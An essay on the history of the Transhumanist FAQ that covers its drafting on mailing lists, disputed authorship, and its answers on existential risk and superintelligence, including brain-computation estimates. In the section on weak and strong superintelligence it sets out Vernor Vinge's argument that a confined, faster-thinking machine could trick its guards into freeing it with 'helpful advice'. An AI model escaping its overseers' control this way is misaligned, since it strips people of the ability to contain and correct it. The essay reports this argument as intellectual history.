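# Superintelligence and existential risk in the Transhumanist FAQ

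## The Transhumanist FAQ and its versions

The Transhumanist FAQ is an introduction to transhumanism in the form of questions and answers. Subscribers to internet mailing lists began drafting it in July 1998. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, its main author, announced the first complete version in February 1999 and published a thorough revision in 2003. The revised text has 36 questions, on subjects including cloning, religion, art and cryonics (storing legally dead people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them). Many of the questions are objections, and the most serious is that the technologies transhumanists hope for could wipe out humanity. Bostrom agrees that they could, then explains to general readers what such a catastrophe might look like, how likely it is and what people might do about it. He could find little research on the subject at the time. One cause he considers is a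 superintelligent machine with the wrong goals.

### Transhumanism and the posthuman

*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) bases transhumanism on the premise that the human species in its current form is at an early phase of its development. It formally defines transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. The movement holds that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, above all with technologies that would eliminate aging and greatly enhance human intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The field covers the "ramifications, promises, and potential dangers" of such technologies and the ethics of developing and using them. Bostrom places great importance on individual choice and holds that people should be equally free to enhance themselves or to decline.

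The definition of transhumanism included danger from the first draft. On 14 July 1998, Bostrom (1998) proposed in *FAQ: General questions* to define transhumanism as the philosophy that advocates using technology to overcome biological limits. The possible consequences he listed included lifelong happiness, the end of disease and, by contrast, the extinction of intelligent life. By 2003 the formal definition included the study of dangers, and the answer that gives it describes work to prevent disasters as essential to the transhumanist agenda.

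A posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that it is no longer unambiguously human by current standards. In the 1998 draft, Bostrom called posthumans a "higher" life-form, as a human is higher than an ape. The 2003 answer drops that phrase and describes capacities instead: intellect far above any human genius, resistance to disease and aging, and control over one's own moods. The word does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. Bostrom allows three kinds of posthuman: a biological human after many cumulative augmentations, an enhanced upload (a mind transferred from a brain to a computer), and a wholly synthetic artificial intelligence. Since an AI can be a posthuman, the distinction between what transhumanists want to become and what they have reason to fear does not match the distinction between people and machines.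 Accordingly, one question in the FAQ covers posthumans and superintelligent machines together.

### The Extropy Institute and the World Transhumanist Association

The Extropy Institute was one of two organisations behind the document. Max More and Tom Morrow founded it in 1992, after publishing the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. They used the word "extropy", coined to mean the opposite of entropy, for both names. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the institute's mailing list as perhaps its most important contribution, since many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. More's version of transhumanism, extropianism, originally had a clear libertarian flavour, though he later distanced himself from it.

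Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. They wanted to bring together transhumanists of all political views and make the movement more academically respectable, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The early date is consistent with Bostrom's *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, a message of 27 March 1998 that circulated principles already under discussion on a WTA list. Bostrom (1999), in *WTA Update 3*, reported 466 members, up from 275 the previous October. By 2005 he put the figure at about 3,000, in more than 100 countries. The WTA later took the name Humanity+.

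In his history, Bostrom counts the FAQ as one of the WTA's two founding documents. It had a wider philosophical scope than the other, the Transhumanist Declaration, which was a short statement of principles.

### From a mailing list to version 2.1

The idea came up on the Extropians list in the thread "Let's do an FAQ!". Greg Burch pointed out that Alcor, a cryonics organisation, and the Extropy Institute already had FAQs that dealt with some of the same questions. In *Re: Let's do an FAQ!*, Bostrom (1998) replied on 5 July that he would probably use much of that material, but had in mind a general FAQ for transhumanism, different from one for cryonics or extropianism.

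Six days later Bostrom (1998), in *Let's work on the FAQ!*, posted 28 preliminary questions, objections and reactions. He asked readers to settle the list of questions first, and planned to take the answers seven at a time. He wanted both full answers of perhaps two paragraphs and one-liners that would be "polemically hard to counter" in debates and interviews. Three or four experienced transhumanists would then write a draft and return it to the list for revision. Two of the 28 entries directly concerned danger: an objection that the new technologies would be used in war and might cause human extinction, and a question about how superintelligent machines would treat humans.

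The next day, in *Re: Let's work on the FAQ!*, Bostrom (1998) confirmed that he had also sent the call to the general transhumanist list and to WTA associates. On 14 July he added questions on art, the singularity and uploading, along with several that Michael Nielsen had suggested, including ones on dangers and superintelligence. He proposed treating everything in the thread as common property that anyone could cut and paste, which makes it hard to trace individual sentences to their writers.

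On 20 February 1999, in *The FAQ is completed!*, Bostrom (1999) announced a text of more than 15,000 words, much longer than he had intended, with contributions from at least 50 people. He had handled objections on the principle that transhumanists should respond vigorously to misunderstandings but admit genuine problems and take them into account. His reasons were partly tactical, since a movement that absorbs a good criticism has "one vulnerable spot less in future encounters". The FAQ is therefore a work of advocacy even where it admits dangers, though Bostrom thought candour was the better way to advocate.

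The revision most readers know is version 2.1, which Bostrom dated October 2003 and the WTA published. He added considerable new material and substantially reworked many of the old sections. In his closing note, he estimates that close to a hundred people contributed in some way to the 1999 version or the revision.

Humanity+ keeps a still later edition, "version 3.0", on the web page *What is Transhumanism?*. It groups the questions differently, but its general and practical answers repeat almost all of the 2003 wording. They still include the forecast, common among transhumanists at the time, that superintelligence would arrive well within the first third of the 21st century.

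The Extropy Institute had its own *Transhumanist FAQ*, which can be confused with this one. It included chapters on the institute's history, board and conferences. KurzweilAI's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2001), an April 2001 notice on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website, gave separate addresses for the two texts.

### Who wrote it

Bostrom's 2003 acknowledgements are the most detailed account of the work. For the first version, he thanks three people above all. Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, supplied the material on which Bostrom based several of the original sections, and his influence was still distinct in the section on transhumanism's historical precedents. Kathryn Aegis, a feminist and disability rights activist, and Natasha Vita-More, an artist, provided substantial chunks of text. In the 1999 announcement, Bostrom had singled out Sandberg and Aegis, crediting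 Aegis with painstaking editing as well as content. An article by Ralph Merkle inspired the presentation of cryonics.

Bostrom names Eliezer Yudkowsky first among those who helped with version 2.0, the revision that led to 2.1. Yudkowsky wrote about artificial intelligence. His *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design AI with benevolent goals, is the only reference under the FAQ's answer on the threat from superintelligent machines. Bostrom credits him with "editorial assistance with the entire document" and many substantive comments. Yudkowsky also appears in the long alphabetical list of people who gave ideas, criticisms or phrases to the first version. Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Institute, which prepares for nanotechnology, also commented on the revision.

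None of this attributes the answers about danger to anyone but Bostrom. The acknowledgements link particular people to the history section, the cryonics section and the definition of transhumanism, but link no one to the passages on extinction or AI. Yudkowsky may have shaped the passages on AI heavily or hardly at all. His role still affects how much weight a reader can put on the FAQ as a precursor of later work. Where its answers agree with Yudkowsky's own writings, the agreement is poor evidence that he and Bostrom reached the same view independently, because Yudkowsky had edited Bostrom's text and appears in its references.

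Credit for the FAQ differs in later accounts. Humanity+ says that transhumanists developed the FAQ in 1998 and made it a formal document in 1999, through the work of Alexander Chislenko, More, Sandberg, Vita-More, James Hughes and Bostrom, and that the WTA adopted the text in 2001. It still mentions Yudkowsky's comments on "particular issues of substance" but omits the statement that he helped with the entire document.

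The *Transhumanist FAQ* published by the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, departs further from the 2003 acknowledgements. The foundation dates the FAQ's development to the mid-1990s and its formal version to 1998. It lists Yudkowsky, but not Bostrom, among the originators, and places Bostrom's involvement only after 2001, when he "added substantial information about future scenarios". Aegis, whom Bostrom had warmly thanked in 1999, is missing from the credits for the original version.

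The dated messages favour Bostrom's chronology. In July 1998 he was still asking which questions a general FAQ should contain, and in February 1999 he presented the finished text. In a message headed *re: FAQs: summary: comments?*, a participant who gathered the drafts from both mailing lists credited Bostrom with posing and articulating most of the questions. Hughes appears in the 2003 acknowledgements only as a commenter on the revision. Chislenko's full name does not appear there, although Bostrom elsewhere remembers him as one of the more thoughtful contributors to the mid-1990s lists.

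The rival accounts may still be partly true. The Extropy Institute had an FAQ before July 1998, and Bostrom said he expected to draw on it. If the Lifeboat Foundation means that some of the material was older than the project, it could well be right. A 2001 adoption by the WTA is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's description of version 1.0 as a founding document, unless this was a formal step taken when the association reorganised that year.

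Most of the evidence for Bostrom's role comes from Bostrom himself, but he wrote much of it in public at the time, to people who had taken part and could contradict him. One of them did so on the day of the announcement, when Vita-More (1999), in *Re: The FAQ is completed!*, disputed a line saying that the definition of transhumanism was based on the contributions of many people, especially Aegis and More. Bostrom answered that he had meant only the definition in the FAQ, and the next day Bostrom (1999), in *Re: The FAQ is completed!*, agreed to change the wording to specify this. The two claims are compatible because Bostrom's history credits More with the first definition of transhumanism in the modern sense, while several people worked on the one in the FAQ.

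Academic publishers have since listed the FAQ under Bostrom's name alone. Addleton Academic Publishers lists a reprint as Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ*, and an extract in a book on religion and the body appeared as Bostrom (2014), *Introduction—The Transhumanist FAQ*. "Main author" is a fairer description, because Bostrom chose the questions, produced the text and, in 2003, took responsibility for its remaining errors.

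### Whose views it records

Bostrom's stated aim was a "broadly based consensus articulation of the basics of responsible transhumanism", useful both to newcomers and to people already in the movement. In 2005 he was slightly more cautious, calling the first version a "consensus or near-consensus document" and adding that it developed themes that had been at most implicit in the movement. The FAQ therefore both recorded what transhumanists already believed and introduced new ideas for them to agree with.

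The method limits what "consensus" can mean here. People who happened to read the mailing lists commented on drafts, and the procedure Bostrom laid out in July 1998 included no vote. A name in the acknowledgements shows that someone helped, perhaps with a single phrase or a criticism, but not that they endorsed every answer. The word "responsible" also limits whose views count, since it leaves room to exclude transhumanists who thought the dangers were exaggerated.

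The 2003 text openly reports disagreement on some points. It says that many transhumanists, "but not all", expected superintelligence in the first half of the century, and that they differed widely on the probability of a singularity. But Bostrom writes as if for all transhumanists when he says they "recognize a moral duty" to promote efforts to reduce the risk of extinction. He had published a paper on that subject in 2002, and the FAQ refers readers to it. It is safer to read the answers about extinction as Bostrom's position, which his collaborators were willing to see in a shared document, than as a measure of opinion in the movement.

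Transhumanists probably agreed least on the political questions that dangerous technologies raise, such as whether governments should restrict them. In July 1998 Bostrom already expected that an extropian edition would need different answers on political and economic questions.

### The questions about danger

Seven questions in the 2003 version contain most of the argument. Question 3.7 is nominally about ethics, but Bostrom uses it to estimate the harm caused by delay.

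| Question in the 2003 version (3.4 and 3.7 shortened) | Matter that bears on danger |
|---|---|
| 2.2 What is molecular nanotechnology? | A hypothetical way to build objects to atomic precision, with machines able to copy themselves, and the need to prepare for its abuse |
| 2.3 What is superintelligence? | Intellects far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, when they might arrive, and how to make their arrival beneficial |
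| 2.7 What is the singularity? | A conjectured burst of extremely rapid change, most likely from an intelligence that improves itself |
| 3.3 Aren't these future technologies very risky? Could they even cause our extinction? | Existential risks, meaning threats of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to the potential of intelligent life, with the gravest examples and an estimate of their total probability |
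| 3.4 If these technologies are so dangerous, should they be banned? | The case against a general ban, and the alternative of influencing the order in which technologies arrive |
| 3.7 Is there any ethical standard by which transhumanists judge "improvement"? | The deaths that slower progress in medicine would cost, as an argument against moratoria |
| 3.9 Will posthumans or superintelligent machines pose a threat to humans who aren't augmented? | Relations between enhanced and unenhanced people, and the obligations of anyone who builds a superintelligence |

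## The first answers about danger, 1998 to 1999

The transhumanists who began the FAQ listed danger among its questions before they had worked out an answer. In July and August 1998 they tried out draft answers, some only a sentence long, on the mailing lists. These drafts are the main evidence of how the project first dealt with extinction and superintelligent machines, because searches have found no copy of the 1999 version. Bostrom may have greatly improved the answers before releasing that version, or dropped some of them.

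### Questions without answers

War was the only cause of extinction in Bostrom's list of 11 July. In his entry about superintelligent machines, he asked neutrally how they would treat "us humans" and did not suggest that they might kill anyone.

Greg Burch grouped the questions under headings, and on 12 July Nielsen (1998) proposed some changes to his arrangement. The question on dangers that Bostrom took from him was probably "Might transhuman technologies be dangerous?" Bostrom (1998) posted it on 16 July among questions about nature and the environment. It was broader than the objection about war because it also covered accidents and harm short of extinction. Bostrom said he was too tired to propose an answer and asked whether anybody had any rhetorical ideas.

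By 25 July he had reworded both of the original entries. The first was now about what would happen if the technologies were used in war, and whether they might cause human extinction. The second was about how "posthumans or superintelligent machines" would treat "humans who aren't augmented". This wording replaced "us humans", which had put every reader on the same side, and separated people who enhance themselves from people who do not. Many transhumanists hoped to be among the enhanced. In 2003 Bostrom changed both questions again, asking whether posthumans and machines would "pose a threat" and removing war from the question about extinction.

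### War and extinction

William John, who ran a website called the Futurist Think Tank, offered an early reply to the war objection in his compilation of 21 July. He assumed that people would keep developing nanotechnology, and thought it equally clear that they needed to monitor and direct the work to prevent malevolent uses. He did not say who should monitor the work, or whether extinction was a real possibility.

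John was speaking only for himself when he copied the questions to his site and wrote "some initial answers of my own". Nielsen thanked him for the effort but wanted Bostrom to go on coordinating the answers, partly because John had not seen the comments people had sent Bostrom privately. On 27 July Bostrom advised John to wait for the final version. He expected it to take no more than a month or so, but it took nearly seven months.

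When Bostrom (1998) posted the questions on society and politics on 25 July, he suggested answers to several but left the one on war and extinction blank. He came closest to answering it when he addressed whether transhumanists think technology will solve all problems. He replied that technology solves nothing by itself. It gives people tools that could solve almost any material problem, provided they have the foresight to take safety measures and cooperate well enough not to use the tools against each other. He called these conditions "big ifs". Since he expected technology to advance by its own momentum, he thought the hardest part would be political.

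Bostrom then considered two ways to survive. Governments might pass and enforce international agreements that prevented hostile military uses, or at least delay such uses until someone had developed effective defences. He wrote that nobody knew whether either would work, "but our survival might depend on it". A subscriber who signed himself JF quoted this passage in a reply the next day. He agreed that nobody knew, but suspected that by then the nation state would be "relatively powerless if not gone", which would leave no one to enforce the agreements.

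Kathryn Aegis filled in the blank a few hours after Bostrom's message. Aegis (1998) considered these questions particularly important because they addressed people's fears about transhumanism more than any others in the FAQ. She recommended a personable style, little jargon and an emphasis on what transhumanists were doing about the issues.

In her proposed answer to the question about war, she argued that new technologies could give people more individual freedom and help them break away from oppressive governments. She saw a general historical trend from brute force towards cooperation, and another towards the peaceful use of military technology. Her example was the internet, which began as part of the military infrastructure and had become mainly a means of research and personal communication. She acknowledged that war was still a brutal reality, but did not discuss extinction.

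Even if Aegis was right about both trends, the second half of the question remains unanswered, because a single war or group of attackers might cause extinction in a world that was otherwise growing more peaceful. The history of the internet shows that civilians can find good uses for a military technology, but armies can keep using it too.

Bostrom gave a fuller account of his own view in *What is Transhumanism?*, a 1998 essay with the same title as the later Humanity+ web page. He revised it slightly in 2001, so some phrases in the revised text may be later than the FAQ drafts. The concern about extinction is no later than those drafts, since he included it in his draft definition of transhumanism on 14 July 1998.

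"Extinction of intelligent life" is seventh on the essay's list of ten possibilities that people would hear discussed in the coming years. Bostrom considers the risks as enormous as the potential benefits. He begins with dangers that people already recognised, such as a military, terrorist or accidental disaster involving nuclear, chemical or biological agents, and then argues that the new technologies threaten something "of a different order altogether". His example is a terrorist group that obtains nanotechnology before adequate defences exist.

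He also doubts whether adequate defence is possible, suggesting that attackers might have a decisive and intrinsic advantage over defenders in a world with nanotechnology. Bostrom did not connect this passage to the one in the FAQ draft, but it creates a difficulty there, because delaying a weapon until defences exist makes sense only if someone can eventually build them. If attackers always win, people would have to prevent hostile use permanently, which makes JF's question about who would enforce the agreements much more serious.

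Bostrom does not mention artificial intelligence in the entry on extinction, although he allows for risks that nobody has yet imagined. Superintelligent machines have their own entry at the top of the list, where he describes what they could do and when they might arrive but mentions no danger. He also proposes no specific measure against extinction in the original part of the essay. His closest suggestion is a general aid to foresight, Robin Hanson's "idea futures", a market in which people would bet on scientific and technological claims. The prices would give policy-makers estimates of, for example, when a breakthrough was likely.

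The essay also criticises what Bostrom calls the "ban-the-new" approach. His examples are people who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth, test-tube babies and cloning because they found them unnatural or abhorrent. His reply to them does not address the fear that a technology could kill everyone, which is a different objection.

Bostrom added a postscript to his 1998 essay in September 2001. He recalled that the main challenge in 1998 had been to make people aware of the developments at all. Since then he had turned to the details and taken more account of "the obstacles and downsides". He now wrote that planning to minimise the risk of accidental or malicious destructive use was a central concern. The postscript is good evidence of how his priorities changed, but it would be a mistake to read the same emphasis into the 1998 essay.

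### How machines would treat humans

Subscribers to the Extropians mailing list were already arguing about the treatment of ordinary humans before Bostrom posted his list. On 5 July, John K Clark had offered an FAQ with very short answers. He answered the question of whether transhuman technologies would make people inhuman with "Possibly inhuman certainly unhuman."

Scott Badger took this up the next day. He expected many people to refuse to become posthuman and wondered how much compassion the posthumans would have for them. He guessed that posthumans would be uninterested rather than cruel, as humans are with apes. People protect apes, study them and sometimes find them entertaining, but are mostly too busy with human affairs to care what apes do.

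Another subscriber, Dwayne, pointed out that humans also use apes in medical research and destroy their habitat. Dan Clemmensen doubted that this was true in general, because people seemed to him more upset about the danger to Rwanda's apes than about the human lives lost in warfare there. Clemmensen may have been right about public feeling, but Dwayne's point holds. People can destroy a forest because they want the land, without any ill will towards the apes in it, so the weaker party can't take much comfort in the stronger one's indifference.

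In the same discussion, one participant cited Michael Moorcock's science fiction novels about bored, near-omnipotent people who keep human time travellers in zoos and trade them like pets. He found this indifference true to life. Sandberg preferred the example of Iain M. Banks's Culture, a powerful fictional civilisation that treats weaker ones with respect. "With power you can also afford to be nice," he argued. In his view, wealthy societies had begun to care about farm animals' living conditions and the environment because they could afford to, while poor people had to put food first.

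Sandberg explains why kindness might require very little of a powerful being, but not why such a being would care in the first place. His example is also awkward, since the people who worry about how farm animals live still eat them.

In his compilation, John had no such doubts. He expected superintelligent machines to behave "in the same rational, ethical manner" as their creators. This assumes that the creators are ethical, but in the previous answer he had warned about people who would use technology malevolently. It also assumes that the machines would keep their creators' ethics. In his answer on the singularity, John imagined a conscious computer that could copy itself and modify its own programs, and he compared the resulting change to a black hole, where existing knowledge breaks down. He did not explain why the machines' ethics would stay predictable through such a change.

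Bostrom was more careful in his draft of 25 July. He began by admitting that it was hard to predict how posthumans or superintelligent machines would behave, and hoped they would treat ordinary humans with tolerance and respect. He saw no obvious reason why they could not live happily with humans, since humans live peacefully with cats and dogs. He added in brackets that the treatment of animals raised for food suggested "a much less appealing analogy".

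The two analogies support opposite conclusions, and the draft gives no reason to prefer the first. People are far more powerful than both dogs and pigs, and treat them differently because they want different things from each. The comparison therefore leads back to the question of what posthumans and machines would want.

Bostrom next argued that if ordinary humans did not want posthumans living among them, the posthumans could settle other planets and solar systems. (The draft omits the "not", but the argument makes no sense without it.) The universe had room for many forms of life, so both groups could get what they wanted. This shows at most that a peaceful arrangement is possible. The stronger party would still have to choose it, and Bostrom went on to ask whether such solutions could be achieved.

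Bostrom answered that humans would themselves build the superintelligences and become the posthumans, and so would seem to be in a position to influence their values. He wrote that transhumanists thought tolerance and diversity should have a central place among the principles "we instil in our mind children". The most important step in the 1998 answers was to treat good behaviour as something that people would have to bring about. John had expected it to follow from the character of the makers.

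The draft does not explain how to do it, and it treats two different problems as one. Someone who builds a machine may be able to design its values, but a posthuman who was once an ordinary person already has values and will go on making choices. Under Bostrom's draft definition, posthumans could choose their mental states and emotions, so one might decide to stop being tolerant. The draft also says "we", but whoever built the first superintelligence might not share the transhumanists' principles. The 2003 answer deals more directly with a machine's goals.

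Bostrom was harsher elsewhere in the same message, where he replied to the worry that only the rich would benefit. He warned that individuals or countries who chose to resist change would be "left behind" and might not progress much beyond their present level. Aegis revised that answer, replacing the warning with encouragement for every society to embrace new technologies.

Aegis was also more sceptical than Bostrom about predicting what posthumans would do. In her proposed answer on posthuman society, she wrote that people could imagine it only from their own experiences and desires, and could not rely on these being relevant to a posthuman. She was not sure that posthumans would want to interact with humans at all. If she was right, the way humans treat pets or livestock is not a reliable guide to how posthumans would treat humans. Her scepticism would also weaken her case for optimism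 about war, because the historical trends she relied on are trends in human behaviour.

Bostrom wrote about machines again on 4 August, in a draft on superintelligence. He asked how people could make its arrival more likely to benefit humans than to harm them. He called for help from many fields, including philosophy, economics and military strategy, but offered no solution.

### Objections with a real point

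On 14 August Bostrom posted the last group of questions. He took one of them, "What if it doesn't work?", to mean that the technologies might never arrive. In that case, he wrote, things would presumably return to the status quo. If nanotechnology and superhuman AI both proved impossible, "that would be disappointing", but people could console themselves with better medicines and faster computers. He did not consider that the technologies might arrive and then go disastrously wrong. At this stage the FAQ covered danger in separate questions, some of them still unanswered, and the subject had little effect on the rest of the document.

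When Bostrom announced the finished text on 20 February 1999, he stated his principle of taking genuine problems into account and rejected the attempt to "wriggle out of the attack through clever rhetoric". Seven months earlier he had been collecting one-liners and rhetorical ideas, but he had wanted full answers then too, so this was mainly a change of emphasis. He also had a practical reason to avoid glib replies, since he told WTA members that the FAQ was partly for journalists and people talking to journalists.

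A critic may argue that people should not pursue these technologies because they could destroy humanity. Under this principle, Bostrom can accept the danger but reject the conclusion. If transhumanism includes preventing catastrophe, the danger is a reason to do that work rather than to give up transhumanism.

This reply is fair if the work can reduce the danger enough. A critic who believes that no defence against nanotechnological weapons is possible has no reason to accept it, and Bostrom's own essay did not rule that out. A movement could also accept the objection in words only, adding "and we must be careful" to its principles and carrying on as before, so the test is whether accepting the danger changes what its members do.

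How far the 1999 version passed that test is unknown, because the few sentences of it that survive in the list messages concern politics and credit. Vita-More's objections on the day of its release concerned the same subjects. Bostrom intended to update the text continuously and invited readers to comment on particular passages through CritLink, a web annotation tool. By the day after the release, he had a new sentence ready on the extropians' politics, subject to the Extropy Institute's approval. A copy from later in 1999 might therefore differ from the text he announced.

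### Half of transhumanism

Bostrom applied the principle to extinction-level dangers in August 1999, in a discussion headed "Present dangers to transhumanism". The subscriber den Otter had raised the subject of technological risks. Sandberg replied that transhumanists needed to publish more good studies of the pros and cons of their ideas, to show that they took the issues seriously. He feared that people would otherwise think them "just naive technophiles".

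Bostrom objected to that reason in his message of 31 August. He understood den Otter to mean that transhumanists should study the risks because they were real, whatever anyone thought of transhumanists. As long as transhumanists thought only about spreading their ideas, they were not serious about "what ought to be one half of transhumanism: anticipating and averting threats". In February he had argued for candour partly for tactical reasons, but he now put the danger first.

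To make room for this second half, he proposed that transhumanists see themselves as favouring certain options that advanced technology would offer, such as longer life, rather than technology in general. Someone who wants longer life can consistently oppose a weapon that would end all life. Transhumanist thinking could then include the danger of malicious nanomachines, which would no longer be an argument against it.

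He admitted that the movement had not yet done this. He thought the Foresight Institute had combined enthusiasm with attention to risk in nanotechnology, but that transhumanists still had "some way to go" in their wider field. He wrote this six months after finishing the FAQ, which suggests that he did not consider its answers on danger sufficient, although he was writing about the movement and did not mention the FAQ.

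Bostrom suggested starting by separating true threats from the smaller threats or "pseudo-threats" that worried the public. He gave destructive uses of nanotechnology and malicious AI as examples of true threats, and put genetically modified food and cloning in the second group. He gave no argument or rule for this division. The previous summer, the extinction objection had mentioned only war, and his question about machines had left open how they would behave. Now he listed AI alongside nanotechnology as a danger in its own right, though the word "malicious" suggests a machine, or a user, that intends harm. He wrote that the next step would be to discuss which strategies could minimise the threats, but he proposed none in that message.

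## What the FAQ meant by superintelligence

In the FAQ, Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect with the capacity to "radically outperform the best human brains" in almost every area. His examples are social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. A chess computer that beats every grandmaster does not meet this standard because it outperforms people in only one field. The abilities Bostrom lists help explain why superintelligence comes up among the dangers. An intellect with superhuman scientific creativity and social skills could invent new weapons and persuade people to build them.

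The definition covers only ability. What a superintelligence would want is a separate question, which Bostrom takes up in his answers on risk.

### The 1998 draft and the 2003 answer

Most of the answer comes from the draft that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list on 4 August 1998, which defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly outperforms" the best human brains. The later wording sets a higher standard, but it also includes an intellect that has superior abilities and hides them or doesn't use them.

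In the draft, Bostrom explained that his definition left open how a superintelligence worked and whether it was conscious. It could be classical AI (programs that apply explicit rules), a neural network (many simple connected units that learn from examples) or a human brain with extra circuitry. The 2003 answer has neither explanation, although it still describes several ways to build a superintelligence. A reader of the later text might assume that a superintelligence must have feelings, although the definition doesn't require them.

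| Point | Draft of August 1998 | 2003 version |
|---|---|---|
| The last invention | Superintelligence "is the last invention" humans will ever need to make | It "may be" the last |
| Humanity's rank | The human species will no longer be the smartest life-form in the known universe | "Biological humanity" would no longer be the smartest |
| Learning from the brain | Neuroscience "will teach us" how the brain computes and learns | This is "one possibility" |
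| Transhumanists' hopes | They tend to want to become superintelligences | Many would like to, but the goal is "long-term and uncertain" |
| Hardware | Moore's law, with no figure for the brain | Estimates of the brain's processing power, and a supercomputer to compare with them |
| The main question | How to make the arrival benefit humans rather than harm them | The same question, about "us" |

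Most of the changes make Bostrom's claims more cautious. The phrase "biological humanity" instead allows enhanced humans to keep first place, which the whole species lost under the 1998 wording.

The 2003 version repeats the 1998 question about benefit and harm almost word for word, and still gives no solution. Bostrom changed his description of it from the "big question" to the "paramount question" and added ethicists to his list of experts.

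### Weak and strong superintelligence

Weak superintelligence is a human intellect running faster than a biological brain, for example after being uploaded to a fast computer. At a thousand times the normal speed, it would experience about two years and nine months in a day.

Strong superintelligence is also qualitatively better than human intelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a dog's brain, which would never equal a human intellect no matter how much it was sped up. Similarly, there may be kinds of intelligence that no human brain could reach at any speed. He suggests that larger or better connected networks of neurons might provide some of these, while others might require a complete reorganisation of the mind.

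The distinction and the dog both appear in an earlier paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993). Vinge wrote of weak and strong "superhumanity" while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested that people could keep such a machine behind physical barriers or rules and examine its results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. He had little doubt that within a few such years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

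The masters could protect themselves by ignoring all the prisoner's advice, but then the prisoner would be useless to them. Vinge was equally doubtful about rules built into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

Bostrom's answer keeps Vinge's two categories but leaves out the argument about confinement. In Vinge's example, speed alone is enough for a confined mind to defeat its guards. Without that argument, weak superintelligence looks like the less worrying kind, a familiar mind that thinks quickly.

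### Whether the line is sharp

Bostrom doubts in both versions that the distinction is clear-cut, but he gives a reason only in the 2003 version. A function is Turing computable if someone can work out its value by following a finite list of exact, mechanical steps. Bostrom argues that a human who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute any such function. According to Church's thesis, he adds, these are exactly the functions that a physical system can compute. It seems to follow that a sufficiently patient human could do anything a strong superintelligence could, since the superintelligence is a physical system.

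Subscribers to the Extropians list had already argued about this. In a July 1998 thread on the singularity, one of them thought it incoherent to use the Church–Turing thesis to show that AI was possible and then expect the resulting machine to go beyond Turing computability.

The argument correctly rules out one meaning of "strong". If Church's thesis holds for all physical systems, which is a bolder claim than the original thesis about what people can calculate by rule, then no machine can compute what is uncomputable for humans. But strong superintelligence only has to solve problems that humans could not solve in any useful time.

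Suppose a superintelligence carries out 10¹⁷ instructions a second, the higher of the FAQ's two main estimates for a human brain. A person working through one instruction a second would need more than three billion years to reproduce one second of its thought. A person sped up a thousandfold would still need more than three million years. To keep pace, the person would have to run 10¹⁷ times faster than normal. By the same estimate, simulating a brain at that speed would take 10³⁴ instructions a second, compared with the superintelligence's 10¹⁷.

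The person would also need the superintelligence's program. They could follow its steps without understanding them, but being able to carry out any program wouldn't help them find a good one.

Bostrom's doubt exposes a weakness in the dog analogy. Humans, unlike dogs, can follow written instructions, and can follow any that are clear enough. Humans may therefore have crossed a threshold that dogs have not. If so, the gap between dogs and humans is a poor guide to the gap between humans and superintelligences.

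### Hardware equal to a brain

Superintelligence requires hardware and software, and Bostrom was more confident about the hardware. He relied on Moore's law, which Gordon Moore first stated in 1965 as a yearly doubling of the number of components on a chip. By 2003 people usually used the term for a doubling of computing power, or of computing power per dollar, which had recently taken between 18 months and two years.

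For the human brain, Bostrom gives a range of common estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions a second by considering how much computing power would replicate the signal processing in the retina. His figure assumes efficient software. The higher estimate comes from counting events in the brain:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses per neuron × 10² spikes a second × 10 instructions per event = 10¹⁷ instructions a second

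A synapse is a connection between neurons, and a spike is the electrical signal that a neuron sends. The calculation allows ten instructions for each spike's effect on each synapse. Bostrom notes that the total would be higher if important processing also happens inside the branches of neurons.

The fastest computer then under construction was IBM's Blue Gene/L, which Bostrom expected to perform about 2 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second when it was ready in 2005. To reach the higher estimate of 10¹⁷, computers had to become 500 times faster, which takes about nine doublings. The fastest computer would reach that speed in about 2018 if speeds doubled every 18 months, or in 2023 if they doubled every two years. Both dates agree with Bostrom's conclusion that human-equivalent hardware was likely within "not much more than a couple of decades".

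If computing power keeps doubling at a steady rate, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power only moderately changes the date when computers match it. If Moravec was right, Blue Gene/L would have twice the power of a brain as soon as IBM switched it on. If the true figure is ten times the higher estimate, the wait is five years longer than that estimate implies.

Vinge reported an even wider range of opinion from a workshop in August 1992. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons were so powerful that computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes 15 years to close and the second about 50. Vinge feared that in the second case hardware would stop improving before it closed the gap.

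Bostrom's extrapolation proved fairly accurate. Blue Gene/L reached about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on a standard benchmark in late 2005, slightly more than he expected. Another IBM supercomputer, Summit, passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018, and the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. The benchmark counts arithmetic operations rather than instructions, so the comparison is approximate.

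Summit was useful for scientific simulations in 2018, but even with hardware that matched the estimate, nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. Vinge had expected such a delay. He thought that writing the software would involve many false starts and that self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the human brain.

The estimate also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind that already exists. A machine that had to learn from experience, as a child does, would need that power for years. Twenty years at 10¹⁷ instructions a second comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ instructions, and researchers would probably have to repeat the process many times before it worked.

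A delay in software could make the arrival of superintelligence more sudden. If computers are a thousand times more powerful than a brain when someone writes an efficient human-level program, the program could run at a thousand times human speed on its first day and would then be a weak superintelligence.

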